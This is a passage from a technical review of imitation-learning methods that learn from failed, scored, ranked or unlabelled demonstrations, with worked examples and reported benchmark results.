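The sums run over all state-action pairs. The second sum is linear in ρ, because the demonstrations fix ρ_G and ρ_B, so it cannot affect convexity. The function ρ log ρ is convex, and multiplying it by 1 − α keeps it convex as long as α is at most 1. At α = 1 the objective is linear, and above 1 it is concave. The argument relies on both KL terms containing the same ρ log ρ, and with other divergences convexity can fail even for a small α.

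For a single decision with no later consequences, the best ρ is proportional to (ρ_G / ρ_B^α)^(1/(1−α)). Suppose that when the cup holds only a tea bag, good demonstrators pour water 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 20 per cent. With α = 0.5, the learner pours 99.7 per cent of the time, so the contrast makes it more reliable than the good demonstrators. If the bad demonstrators also pour 90 per cent of the time, the learner does too, because the bad data have no effect where good and bad runs agree.

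Hoang and colleagues assume that labelled runs are scarce but unlabelled ones plentiful. They write ρ_U for the occupancy measure of the good and unlabelled runs together and rearrange the objective as

minimise over ρ: (1 − α) × KL(ρ ‖ ρ_U) − E_ρ[Ψ(s, a)]
where Ψ = log(ρ_G / ρ_U) − α × log(ρ_B / ρ_U)

The divergence keeps the learner close to recorded behaviour, and Ψ acts as a reward. Two classifiers supply the ratios, one trained to distinguish good runs from the pooled data and the other to distinguish bad runs from it. A classifier output of c corresponds to a ratio of c / (1 − c).

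The table gives Ψ for some invented ratios, with α = 0.5.

| Step | ρ_G / ρ_U | ρ_B / ρ_U | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour the water | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| Pick up the cup | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.20 |
| Serve a dry cup | 0.25 | 2 | −1.73 |
| Wipe up a spill | 0.25 | 2 | −1.73 |

ContraDICE uses Ψ to estimate Q, the long-run value of each recorded action. It then trains the policy by behaviour cloning on the pooled data, weighting each action by exp(Q/β), where β controls how sharply the weights differ. The exact objective contains exponentials that make training unstable, so Hoang and colleagues replace it with a simpler bound. When they kept the exponentials and limited their size instead, training no longer crashed but the policies were worse.

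ContraDICE was tested on 18 datasets covering simulated walking robots, a robot hand and a kitchen. Each dataset had one good run, 10 or 25 bad ones and a large unlabelled set of mostly lower-quality runs with some expert ones mixed in. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert.

| Method | Labelled runs it uses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |
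| ContraDICE with α = 0 | Good | 78.8 |
| ReCOIL, the best earlier method | Good | 56.6 |
| Behaviour cloning on the unlabelled set | None | 26.4 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| DWBC-GB, an older method adapted to use bad runs | Good and bad | 9.2 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the bad runs. The benefit of the bad runs varied a lot by task. They raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1 on one object-moving task, but added only 0.3 on one door-opening task, where the score was already 104.7. The last row shows that labelled failures don't help a method that handles them badly.

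Hoang and colleagues also varied the number of bad runs. ContraDICE did well with only one. When it had a single good run, ten bad runs were enough for its best performance in the walking and hand tasks. Without any bad runs, it needed three to five good ones to reach its best performance. They estimate that two to five bad runs help about as much as one good run. They also tried an adapted version with α of 1 or more, which helped in some cases but did poorly overall.

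Hoang and colleagues drew the "bad" runs in these tests from lower-quality datasets, not from runs labelled as failures. In four of the hand tasks, the bad runs were human demonstrations. They came from the same source as most of the unlabelled data, so labelling a few of them may mainly have helped the learner find the expert runs among that data. Failures that a reviewer has picked out of an otherwise good set might be more or less useful than these runs.

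### When only the bad runs have labels

SafeDICE, a 2023 method, has a small set of runs labelled bad and a large unlabelled set. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, describe how it works. It treats the unlabelled data as a mixture of good and bad behaviour and subtracts the bad part:

ρ_G = (ρ_U − ε × ρ_B) / (1 − ε)

Here ρ_U is the occupancy measure of the unlabelled runs. The equation is the formula for the mixture policy's occupancy measure, rearranged to give the good demonstrator's. If 20 per cent of the unlabelled tea-making runs end with a dry cup, and all the runs labelled bad do, setting ε to 0.2 gives a good demonstrator who never serves a dry cup. Setting it to 0.1 gives one who serves a dry cup in 11 per cent of runs, and setting it to 0.3 gives an impossible negative frequency.

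The subtraction also assumes that every unlabelled run is either safe or dangerous, but a driver who brakes slightly late is neither. Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeDICE on data with a range of safety levels, and it mostly did about as well as cloning everything. Its low score in the ContraDICE tests is less informative, because SafeDICE had no labelled good run to work from.

Learning is harder still without any good demonstrations. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* that naively mixing successes with failures often makes policies worse or unstable, citing *No Experts, No Problem*, a 2025 paper on avoidance learning from bad demonstrations. Keeping the failures separate still leaves the task undefined. Without the good data, ContraDICE's objective rewards any behaviour absent from the bad runs, so a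 robot that stays in the corner and never touches the kettle would satisfy it perfectly. Something else has to define the task, such as unlabelled runs that mostly succeed, or a reward.

### Which step went wrong

Labelling a whole run as failed does not identify the mistake. Someone who makes tea without water may do everything else correctly, and a learner that avoids the entire run will also avoid picking up the cup. This is the *credit-assignment problem*. The problem is probably common, since the failed attempts in Miyamoto and colleagues' cube-lifting data did not measurably harm the policy.

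Comparing failures with successes solves part of the problem. In the table of Ψ values, picking up the cup keeps a small positive reward because it is as common in good runs as in bad ones. But wiping up a spill gets the same penalty as serving a dry cup, even though wiping is the right response, because the successful runs contain no spills to wipe up. A learner trained this way may be discouraged from the recovery behaviour it will need after its own mistakes.

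OSIL, Burnwal and colleagues' own method, tries to infer the cost of each step from labels on whole runs. Its bad runs complete the task but break safety rules, like a driver who arrives on time after running a red light. The unlabelled runs also complete the task, with varying degrees of safety. A neural network gives every step a cost c between 0 and 1, and the discounted sum of these is the cost C of the run. Training adjusts the network to make

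exp(C_bad) / (exp(C_bad) + exp(C_unlabelled))

as large as possible for pairs of runs, one of each kind. If both drivers indicate before a turn, raising the cost of indicating adds the same amount to both totals and leaves the fraction unchanged. Raising the cost of running a red light increases it. The network therefore learns to put the cost on steps that are more common in the bad runs. A second training objective gives similar internal representations to steps that occur close together in the same run. The policy then clones the unlabelled runs, with a penalty for actions that lead to high costs later.

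Burnwal and colleagues report that, in six simulated tasks with speed limits or obstacles, OSIL outperformed the best competing method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8 while earning high rewards. In one task, they replaced a fifth of the bad runs with runs from the unlabelled set. OSIL still did better than the other methods, but its performance fell as the share of wrong labels rose.

It is less certain how well OSIL finds the bad steps. Burnwal and colleagues compared the predicted cost of whole runs with the true cost, and the two matched well in three tasks and partly in the other three. But a model could get the totals right while putting the cost on the wrong steps. For example, if reckless drivers also tend to use the left lane, the left lane will look dangerous. In two tasks, OSIL earned less reward with its inferred costs than with the true ones, which is consistent with it also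 penalising some harmless steps.

Labels for individual steps would be more direct. Reviewers can record when a run went wrong, as annotators did for *RoboFailAtlas*, so that only the steps from that point on count as bad. This takes more work, and the visible failure may come well after its cause. For example, a cup may fall halfway to the table because the robot gripped it poorly at the start.

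Pan and Shen (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a task into sub-tasks and ask people for new demonstrations of whichever one the learner performs poorly on. In path-planning tests, this needed only a fraction of the demonstration data that a standard IRL method used. It also gives the learner a correct example of the difficult part, which a label on a failed run cannot provide.

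### Knowing what to do instead

A task usually has far more ways to fail than to succeed. Burnwal and colleagues encountered this problem when they added runs that had made little progress to OSIL's bad set in two navigation tasks. None of the methods they tested learned a safe policy. They point out that a robot can miss its goal by standing still, going in circles or heading in almost any wrong direction, and that a small set of failures cannot cover all of these.

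Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using failures to evaluate actions, but not as examples to copy. They trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross cluttered rooms, using recordings of successful runs and of runs that ended in a collision. They used both kinds of run to train a value function, which estimates the return from each action. The policy copies actions only from the successful runs, giving more weight to those the value function rates highly. Collisions can thus teach the robot to prefer a successful run that kept its distance from a table leg over one that nearly hit it.

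| Training method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Same, with collisions mixed in | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Same, with collisions used only for the value function | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Mixing the collisions into everything gave the worst result, and using them but keeping them out of the policy gave the best. But the best method improved on leaving the collisions out by only 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance, since the collision rates for these two methods varied by roughly 1.6 to 2.7 points. Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on two real robots, but they report individual routes rather than success rates. On the courses they show, the failure-aware policy finished, while the others crashed or got stuck.

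Their method needs a reward for every recorded step, including one for progress towards the goal and a penalty for collisions. It is therefore closer to reinforcement learning from recorded data than to imitation, and it can't be used without a reward function. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, also combine failures with a reward, for tasks in which the reward is rare. They train a discriminator to measure how much the learner's behaviour differs from past failures and use the result as an additional, more frequent reward. They report that this is competitive with existing methods.

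A learner that also receives a reward can benefit from following even a demonstrator that never succeeds. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated frozen lake of 36 by 36 squares, with holes in about a third of them. The only safe route passes through gaps in five walls and takes 25 turns. The ice is slippery, so 30 per cent of the time the learner slips at a right angle to the intended direction. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

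Their "expert" was a planner that finds the shortest path and tries to follow it. The path passes close to the holes and the planner doesn't account for slipping, so it never reached the goal. During training, the planner and the learner took turns controlling movement in blocks of several steps. The learner imitated the planner during the planner's blocks and learned from reward during its own. The planner's share of control rose automatically when its blocks earned clearly more reward than the learner's and fell otherwise, until the learner could act alone.

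| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 0% |
| Clone the planner, then learn from reward | 0% |
| Kickstarting (imitate the planner while learning from reward) | 3.7% |
| JSRL (the planner starts each run and the learner takes over) | 27.6% |
| Alternating blocks | 98.5% |

Every method in the table used the same reward, so the experiment does not directly measure what the reward contributed, but the set-up makes its role fairly clear. The reward alone was useless because a learner starting from scratch never reached the goal to receive it. The planner supplied a route that took the learner far enough across the lake to have some chance of reaching the goal. But all the planner's own runs failed, so imitation alone could not teach the learner to stay further from the holes. It could learn this only from the reward, after some of its departures from the route had ended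 at the goal.

None of these methods treated the planner's runs as something to avoid. Like Grollman and Billard's robot, the learner stayed near a failed attempt and searched for what was wrong with it, but here it could use the reward to confirm when it had found the answer. Unlike a file of recorded failures, the planner could also respond from any position the learner reached during training.

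## When some demonstrations are scored or ranked

If demonstrations are labelled only as successes or failures, a slow success gets the same label as a perfect one. People who watch recordings can often make finer distinctions by scoring runs or picking the better of two. They don't have to judge the whole dataset, because a learner can often use a few judgements to estimate the quality of the other runs.

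### Weighting each pair by its score

Wu and colleagues use *confidence scores*, c(s, a), which estimate the probability that a demonstrated state-action pair came from a good demonstrator. They argue that scores can be easier to collect than good demonstrations. For example, a basketball fan can judge a pass without being able to make it.

Their first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), uses Bayes' rule to recover the good demonstrator's behaviour from the mixture:

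ρ_G(s, a) = [c(s, a) / c̄] × ρ_mix(s, a)

Both occupancy measures here add up to 1, and c̄ is the mean score, which estimates the share of good data, 1 − ε. Giving each pair the weight c / c̄ turns an average over the whole dataset into an average over the good part. In GAIL, only the term for the demonstrations changes:

maximum over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_data[(c / c̄) × log(1 − D(s, a))]

Suppose ten recorded pairs come from the state with only a tea bag in the cup. Eight are pours, each scored 0.9, and two are dry cups, each scored 0.1. Dividing each score by the mean of 0.74 gives a pour a weight of 1.22 and a dry cup a weight of 0.14. The dry cups' share of the total weight falls from 20 per cent to about 2.7 per cent, and a learner that matches the weighted data serves a dry cup that often.

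The remaining 2.7 per cent comes from the score of 0.1, which means that one dry cup in ten came from a good demonstrator. Someone who is sure that good demonstrators never serve dry cups should score those cups 0. Small differences between low scores matter. Scoring the dry cups 0.3 instead of 0.1 raises their share to 7.7 per cent. Halving every score leaves the shares unchanged, because the mean score halves too.

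To score the remaining pairs, 2IWIL trains a classifier. Each scored pair counts as a good example with weight c and as a bad one with weight 1 − c. The classifier also uses the unscored pairs, which makes it less dependent on the few that happen to have scores. It minimises

E_scored[c × ℓ(g) + (1 − c − u) × ℓ(−g)] + E_unscored[u × ℓ(−g)]

where g is the classifier's output, positive for pairs it rates as good, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as its argument becomes more negative. The share of pairs without scores is u. The two terms containing u cancel on average, because the scored pairs are a random sample of the data.

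### Adding bad behaviour to the learner's side

Any error in the predicted scores carries over into 2IWIL's weights. The second method in the same paper, IC-GAIL, avoids this by not predicting scores at all. It leaves the dataset unweighted and has the discriminator compare it with a blend of the learner's behaviour and the bad demonstrators':

c̄ × ρ_π + (1 − c̄) × ρ_B

The blend combines the learner's behavior with the scored pairs, each weighted by 1 − c to represent the bad demonstrators. It matches the data only when the learner behaves like the good demonstrator.

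In the tea example, the bad part contains 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 pours and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 dry cups. To match the data, the learner has to supply the remaining 7.2 pours and 0.2 dry cups. It therefore serves a dry cup 2.7 per cent of the time, the same rate as with 2IWIL.

IC-GAIL learns slowly when good data are rare, because the learner's behaviour then makes up too little of the blend to affect the discriminator much. Wu and colleagues therefore set the learner's share to at least 0.7, which introduces a bias. If only a third of the data are good, even a learner whose blend matched the data exactly would take about 52 per cent of its behaviour from the bad demonstrators.

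They tested both methods on five simulated robots. An optimal policy and two half-trained ones each supplied a third of the data, and 20 per cent of the pairs had scores. Both methods beat plain GAIL by a wide margin overall. 2IWIL learned faster, but IC-GAIL tended to end with better policies and came close to optimal on four robots. Given the bias, these near-optimal results suggest that the learner did not match the blend exactly. The gains were smaller on a two-legged walker, perhaps because it had too few scores.

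GAIL trained only on the scored pairs did better on every robot with weights than without, but still fell short of the optimal policy. Adding more unscored pairs improved both new methods.

Wu and colleagues also added random noise to the scores in a test on a four-legged robot, and both methods still performed well. The test does not support their conclusion that the methods are robust enough for human scorers, because random errors partly cancel, while errors from misunderstanding the task would not. Before the noise was added, the scores came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations, not from people.

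### Probabilities and marks for quality

Suppose five of six recorded drivers brake late at a junction, each scored 0.2, and the sixth brakes early, scored 0.8. 2IWIL weights each demonstration by its score, so late braking gets a total weight of 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and early braking gets 0.8. The learner therefore brakes late more often than not. *PN-GAIL* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with these numbers to argue that 2IWIL can favour bad behaviour just because it is common.

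Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. If 0.2 is the probability that an instance of late braking came from a good driver, good drivers do brake late slightly more than half the time, and 2IWIL is right. If 0.2 is a quality rating, early braking is better and the learner should prefer it, however few drivers did it. People asked to score demonstrations will probably rate quality, since few could estimate the probability.

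PN-GAIL changes the discriminator's objective so that each demonstrated pair counts partly as something to imitate and partly as something to avoid:

maximum over D of E_π[log D] + E_data[c × log(1 − D)] + E_data[(1 − c) × log D]

The last term, which is new, trains the discriminator to treat low-scoring demonstrations like the learner's own behaviour, which lowers their reward. The policy's reward is −log D, which cannot exceed −log(1 − c) for a pair with score c. This limit is 0.22 for late braking and 1.61 for early braking. Under 2IWIL, the reward has no upper limit when a pair is common in the data and rare in the learner's behaviour.

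For this single decision, we can calculate where each method settles.

| Method | How often the learner brakes late |
|---|---|
| GAIL | 83% |
| 2IWIL | 56% |
| PN-GAIL | 28% |

PN-GAIL comes closest to the right behaviour if the scores are marks, but is wrong if they are probabilities. Even with marks, it doesn't eliminate late braking, because it still has a term that imitates the data. In the tea example, where the better action is also the more common one, it pours every time.

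PN-GAIL also corrects 2IWIL's classifier. When 80 per cent of the pairs have no score, 1 − c − u (where c is a pair's score and u is the unscored share) is negative for any scored pair above 0.2, so the classifier can keep lowering its loss by pushing its prediction for that pair towards 1. It also gives the unscored pairs scores that are too low. Liu and colleagues add a balancing term, which reduced the average error in the scores from 0.21 to 0.06 on the four-legged robot and from 0.36 to 0.29 on a swimming robot.

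PN-GAIL earned the highest return in all six tasks. The clearest gain was on the pendulum, where four fifths of the data came from a half-trained policy. PN-GAIL learned a nearly optimal policy, while the competing methods failed. This task suits PN-GAIL, which treats scores as measures of quality, because the pendulum scores were normalised rewards. The other five tasks reused Wu and colleagues' data and scores. On the walker, neither 2IWIL nor IC-GAIL did better than plain GAIL this time. In some tasks PN-GAIL lost much of its advantage when it used the old classifier, so the new discriminator does not explain all of the improvement.

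Resemblance to a good demonstrator is also a poor measure of quality because an action the expert would not take can still be better than what the learner currently does. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that weights based on resemblance discard such actions, and proposes instead weighting actions by how much they would improve on the learner's current policy.

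### Learning a reward from rankings

People can compare two runs and pick the better one instead of scoring each run. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that learns a reward from such comparisons. T-REX first trains a neural network to give each state a reward, so that better runs get higher totals. It then trains a policy by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward.

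If R_i and R_j are the total predicted rewards of runs i and j, the model's probability that run j is better is

P(j better than i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. A constant reward, which makes any set of demonstrations look optimal, gives every comparison a probability of one half and so fits the judgements badly. T-REX does not require the demonstrator's actions, so it can learn from video alone.

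A dozen ranked runs give only 66 pairwise comparisons, too few to train a large network. T-REX therefore compares thousands of short extracts and gives each the rank of the run it came from. Some of the resulting comparisons are wrong, since a bad run can contain a good stretch.

This approach can produce a policy better than every demonstration. Suppose three robots walk at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and a person ranks the faster ones higher. GAIL would learn a mixture of the three that averages 2 metres per second. A reward equal to speed fits the ranking, and a policy that maximises it walks as fast as the robot can. However, a reward that rises up to 3 metres per second and then falls fits the ranking equally well, so the result depends on which reward the network learns.

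Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games with 12 demonstrations each, all from partly trained agents. When they ranked the demonstrations by true score, T-REX beat the best one in seven games. They repeated the test with rankings from crowd workers, who watched pairs of videos and chose the better player. Six workers judged each pair, and the most common answer decided it. The table shows six of the games.

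| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true rankings | T-REX, crowd rankings | Crowd accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |

Each T-REX figure comes from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. With crowd rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The accuracy of the rankings does not predict success well. T-REX succeeded on Beam Rider with rankings that were 63 per cent accurate but failed on Pong with 80 per cent. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated up to about 15 per cent wrong comparisons when the errors were random.

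### When extrapolation fails

T-REX fails when the learned reward stops tracking the true one outside the range of the demonstrations. To check for this, Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on runs much better than any demonstration. The returns agreed well in five games, and T-REX clearly beat the demonstrator in all five. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games with no decisive win or loss. Agreement was weaker for a four-legged robot, which travelled a distance of 7.3 when trained with T-REX, compared with 54.6 in the best demonstration.

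Games that combine a maze with several objectives were especially hard for T-REX, which scored nothing in Hero and failed to beat human novices in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman. Players in these games have to collect things and avoid enemies while finding their way, so a single measure of progress that separates bad runs from mediocre ones may be a poor guide to playing well.

A high score doesn't prove that the extrapolation worked. The reward learned for Q*bert tracked the true score poorly, but the policy learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained. This happened to raise the true score, but a policy free to depart from the demonstrations could also have learned something useless or harmful.

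Too few rankings can also cause failure. Zhang and colleagues gave T-REX 200 demonstrations of a simulated arm reaching for a target but ranked only ten of them, and its average return was −66.4. GAIL, which imitated all 200 without rankings, did about as badly at −60.9, but AIRL, a related method, averaged −25.9 with the same data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ten ranked runs covered too few situations for T-REX to learn a general reward. T-REX ignores unranked demonstrations, whereas 2IWIL would have used them.

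### Adjusting the weights during training

Zhang and colleagues' own method, confidence-aware imitation learning (CAIL), starts from a few rankings but uses the other demonstrations too. Each state-action pair has an adjustable weight. The underlying learner is AIRL, whose return settles at the demonstrators' average when all the weights are equal. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Take a trial step of AIRL with the current weights.
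2. Check whether the resulting reward function puts the ranked runs in the right order, and change the weights in the direction that reduces ranking errors.
3. Go back and take the real training step with the new weights.

CAIL therefore uses the rankings to determine which demonstrations to trust, but still learns its behaviour by imitation, so the data must contain behaviour worth copying. This makes CAIL less likely than T-REX to produce strange behaviour, but also less able to do much better than the best behaviour in the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ranking error keeps falling under certain conditions, mainly that steps which improve the imitation also improve the ranking.

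On the reaching task, CAIL's average return was −7.8, compared with −23.1 for 2IWIL, −25.9 for unweighted AIRL and −4.3 for the optimal policy. On the four-legged robot, CAIL averaged 3,826 and 2IWIL 3,474, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also puts 2IWIL at a disadvantage, because the scores it was given came from spacing the ranked runs evenly between 0 and 1, and real differences in quality are rarely even. When a real robot arm had to move a bottle past an obstacle, CAIL succeeded in all 100 trials and AIRL in 33.

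CAIL needed few rankings. On the reaching task it scored −8.0 with a single comparison between two of the 200 runs, and −7.8 with all of them ranked. The demonstrations came from five policies of clearly different quality, so one comparison may have been enough to show which direction was better. It probably would not be enough for a dataset whose demonstrations fail in different ways, such as one in which some people forget the water and others spill it.

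### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Sometimes nobody has judged the runs, but there is a record of who made each one. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this to separate what the demonstrators have in common from their individual faults. They call their method IRLEED. It assumes that demonstrator k acts on the reward

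(θ + b_k) · φ

where θ holds the true weights on the features φ and b_k is that person's misunderstanding. A second number, β_k, measures how precisely the person acts on this reward. Someone with a large b_k and a large β_k does the wrong thing consistently, and someone with a small β_k acts erratically.

IRLEED fits all these quantities together. For each person, it compares the average features of their runs with the averages the model predicts, and uses the gap to update both b_k and θ. People with a higher β_k have more influence on θ. Maximum-entropy IRL is the special case in which every b_k is 0 and every β_k is 1.

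Adding any constant to θ and subtracting it from every b_k leaves the fit unchanged, so Beliaev and Pedarsani cannot guarantee that IRLEED finds the true reward. In their neural-network version, a penalty keeps the individual deviations small. Suppose that eight of ten equally precise tea-makers act as if water were worth +1 and two as if it were worth −1. The squared deviations are smallest when the shared value is 0.6, so a policy that maximises the shared reward always pours. But if all ten believe that water is worth −1, the model fits perfectly with a shared value of −1 and every deviation at zero.

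IRLEED did 30.3 per cent better than maximum-entropy IRL on average across 121 sets of simulated demonstrations in a small grid world. Its advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were precise but biased. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's bias independently around zero, so the biases tended to cancel, and the tests provide little evidence of how well IRLEED handles mistakes that people share.

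IRLEED also helped with data from very different sources. On the game Space Invaders, adding human recordings to an expert program's runs raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, while the score of the same learner without expertise estimates stayed at about 755. On the hopping robot, IRLEED did better than that learner on a mixture of one expert run and two worse ones, but training on the expert run alone still gave a better policy.

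### Labelling costs

| What people supply | Method | Amount in the main tests | Source of the labels in those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for state-action pairs | 2IWIL, IC-GAIL, PN-GAIL | 20% of pairs | A classifier or the true reward |
| Comparisons between runs | T-REX | 66 comparisons of 12 runs | True returns, then crowd workers |
| A ranking of a few runs | CAIL | 10 of 200 runs | True returns |
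| The demonstrator's identity | IRLEED | Every run | Known source |

Scores contain the most information, because they show how much better one demonstration is than another. They also apply to single steps, so a learner can keep the good parts of a bad run. But scoring individual steps takes a lot of work, and a person has to see the rest of the run to score some of them. PN-GAIL reduces this work. On the four-legged robot, it did only slightly worse when the share of scored pairs fell from 20 per cent to 1 per cent.

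Scorers also need a common standard. Zhang and colleagues note that a cautious person may give a demonstration a lower score than an optimistic person would. They can still agree on which of two runs is better, which is the main argument for rankings. Comparing every pair takes much more work as the dataset grows, since 200 runs make 19,900 pairs, but CAIL's results suggest that comparing a few of them may be enough.

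Recording who gave each demonstration takes almost no effort if it is done at the time. This information doesn't help when there is only one demonstrator, and it helps little when a person's skill varies a lot from run to run. Without even this information, a learner needs some other assumption, usually that most of the data is good.

### When the scorer shares the mistake

If the scorer of the ten tea-making pairs does not notice the missing water and gives every pair 0.9, the weights are equal and 2IWIL goes back to serving 20 per cent of its cups dry. If the scorer believes that tea is made without water, they reverse the scores, giving each pour 0.1 and each dry cup 0.9. The dry cups then have 1.8 of the total weight of 2.6, so the learner serves 69 per cent of its cups dry, far more than the demonstrators did.

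With the same reversed scores, PN-GAIL never pours the water. T-REX would do the same if people ranked the dry runs higher and its network learned that water was the reason. Methods that extrapolate further beyond their data when the judgements are right also make larger errors when the judgements are wrong.

More scorers help only if they make different mistakes. A vote among six people corrects most individual mistakes, but if most of them share a misconception, the vote will reflect it. IRLEED doesn't use scorers, but it fails in the same way when every demonstrator is wrong about the same thing.

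A scorer who did not record the demonstrations is therefore more useful than one who did, especially if they can check the result directly, such as by tasting the tea. Known bad runs can be used to test both scorers and automatic screening methods. If a scorer rates these runs highly, they need a better description of the task before anyone trains a policy.

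## When nothing is labelled: relying on a good majority

Many demonstration sets come without labels, scores or any record of who made each run. Methods for this case usually rely on the *majority assumption*, that more than half of the data is good. They look for behaviour that most of the data share and reduce the influence of the rest.

### Keeping the runs that agree

R-MaxEnt, from Hussein and colleagues, gives each demonstration d a weight w_d between 0 and 1. The user supplies M, the number of demonstrations that can be trusted, and the weights must add up to M. The method then solves

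minimise over w, maximise over π: Σ_d w_d × Σₛ p(s | d) × H(π(· | s))

Here p(s | d) is how often run d is in state s, and H(π(· | s)) is the entropy of the policy's action distribution in that state. The policy must also match the average features of the weighted runs. For any weights, the maximisation finds the most random policy that matches those averages, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The minimisation then picks weights for which even this policy has little randomness, which happens when the heavily weighted runs take the same actions in the same states.

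Hussein and colleagues point out that maximising entropy in this way is equivalent to fitting by maximum likelihood. R-MaxEnt therefore searches, in effect, for the M runs that a single policy can predict best, and gives those runs a weight of 1 and the others 0.

Suppose eight of ten tea-makers pour the water and two serve a dry cup. With M = 8, keeping the eight who pour gives an entropy of zero for this decision, while keeping six of them and the two dry demonstrations gives 0.56. R-MaxEnt therefore drops the dry demonstrations. With M = 9, it must give them a total weight of 1, and the learner serves a dry cup 11 per cent of the time.

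Setting M too low is also risky. The two dry runs match each other as closely as any two good runs do, so with M = 2, R-MaxEnt might keep only the dry runs. To rule this out, M has to be larger than the number of bad runs, which is hard to guarantee without knowing how many there are.

Entropy measures how much the demonstrators agree, even if most of them are wrong. If eight people serve a dry cup and two pour the tea, R-MaxEnt with M = 8 discards the only two correct demonstrations. The learner then serves every cup dry, whereas ordinary behaviour cloning would have got a fifth of them right.

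### Where R-MaxEnt breaks down in tests

The smallest test appears only in the workshop version by Hussein and colleagues. An agent had to cross a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite one. R-MaxEnt gave every bad run a weight of zero, but its accuracy still varied.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two correct | 100% |
| Two correct, one adversarial | 83% |
| Two correct, three random | 92% |

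The bad runs had no weight, so they can't have lowered the scores directly. A more likely cause is that the learner had fewer squares to learn from, because the two correct runs followed different paths in the first test but the same path in each of the others.

Hussein and colleagues then used two standard control problems. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and in Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upwards. Each dataset had six demonstrations, and in the bad ones, the action at every step was the opposite of the expert's.

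With six good runs, R-MaxEnt did worse than GAIL and two related methods. Those methods also trained in the simulator for 1.5 million steps in total, while R-MaxEnt used only the recordings. When two of the six runs were bad, R-MaxEnt gave them a weight of 0 and the good ones a weight of 1, while the other methods got worse. In the workshop version, every method performed about as badly as a random policy once bad runs outnumbered good ones.

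We would expect R-MaxEnt to learn the opposite policy here, because runs that always take the opposite action are perfectly consistent with each other. In Mountain Car, that policy would probably score about the same as a random one, since neither gets the car up the hill, so that result doesn't show which one R-MaxEnt learned.

For the tea-making test, three people each made tea 12 times, doing the steps in whatever order they liked, which gave 36 demonstrations. A video-recognition network identified seven basic actions, such as adding milk or stirring. Each state recorded which of these actions had happened, so there were 2⁷ = 128 possible states. The features described which actions came before which others, so that the learner could accept more than one valid order.

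Hussein and colleagues then added runs with a missing ingredient. Behaviour cloning became less accurate as the number of these runs grew, while R-MaxEnt stayed accurate until the faulty runs outnumbered the good ones. The people in the study did not make these mistakes themselves, so the test shows that R-MaxEnt can reject runs with a missing ingredient, but not how often real mistakes look like that. R-MaxEnt is also not guaranteed to find the best weights, because its optimisation problem is not convex. The method works only with a fixed list of actions.

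### Taking the median of small batches

Behaviour cloning minimises an average loss, which a few extreme values can change a lot. A median is much harder to shift. For the ten tea-makers, a policy that pours 80 per cent of the time has a lower average loss than one that pours 99 per cent of the time. The 99 per cent policy is better, and it has the lower median loss, at 0.01 compared with 0.22.

The robust behaviour cloning of Liu and colleagues uses a *median of means*. It shuffles the state-action pairs into batches of size b, averages the loss within each batch and takes the median of the averages. To choose a policy π, it compares π with a rival policy π′:

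minimise over π, maximise over π′: median over batches j of [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)]

ℓ_j(π) is the average loss of π on batch j. The maximisation finds the rival that beats π by the most on the median batch, and the minimisation finds the π that is hardest to beat.

The batches must be small, with size b at most 1/(3ε). Out of N pairs, εN are bad, and each can spoil at most one batch. There are N/b batches, so the spoiled share is at most εb, which is no more than a third. Most batches are therefore clean, however an adversary chooses the bad pairs.

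If ε is 0.1, the largest allowed batch has three pairs. When the bad pairs are spread at random, a batch of three contains none of them with probability 0.9³, or 73 per cent. For a batch of ten, the probability is only 35 per cent, so the median batch would usually contain bad data.

| ε | Largest batch allowed | Chance that it is clean | Chance that a batch of ten is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 74% | 60% |
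| 0.10 | 3 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 72% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 1 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.40 | None | – | 0.6% |

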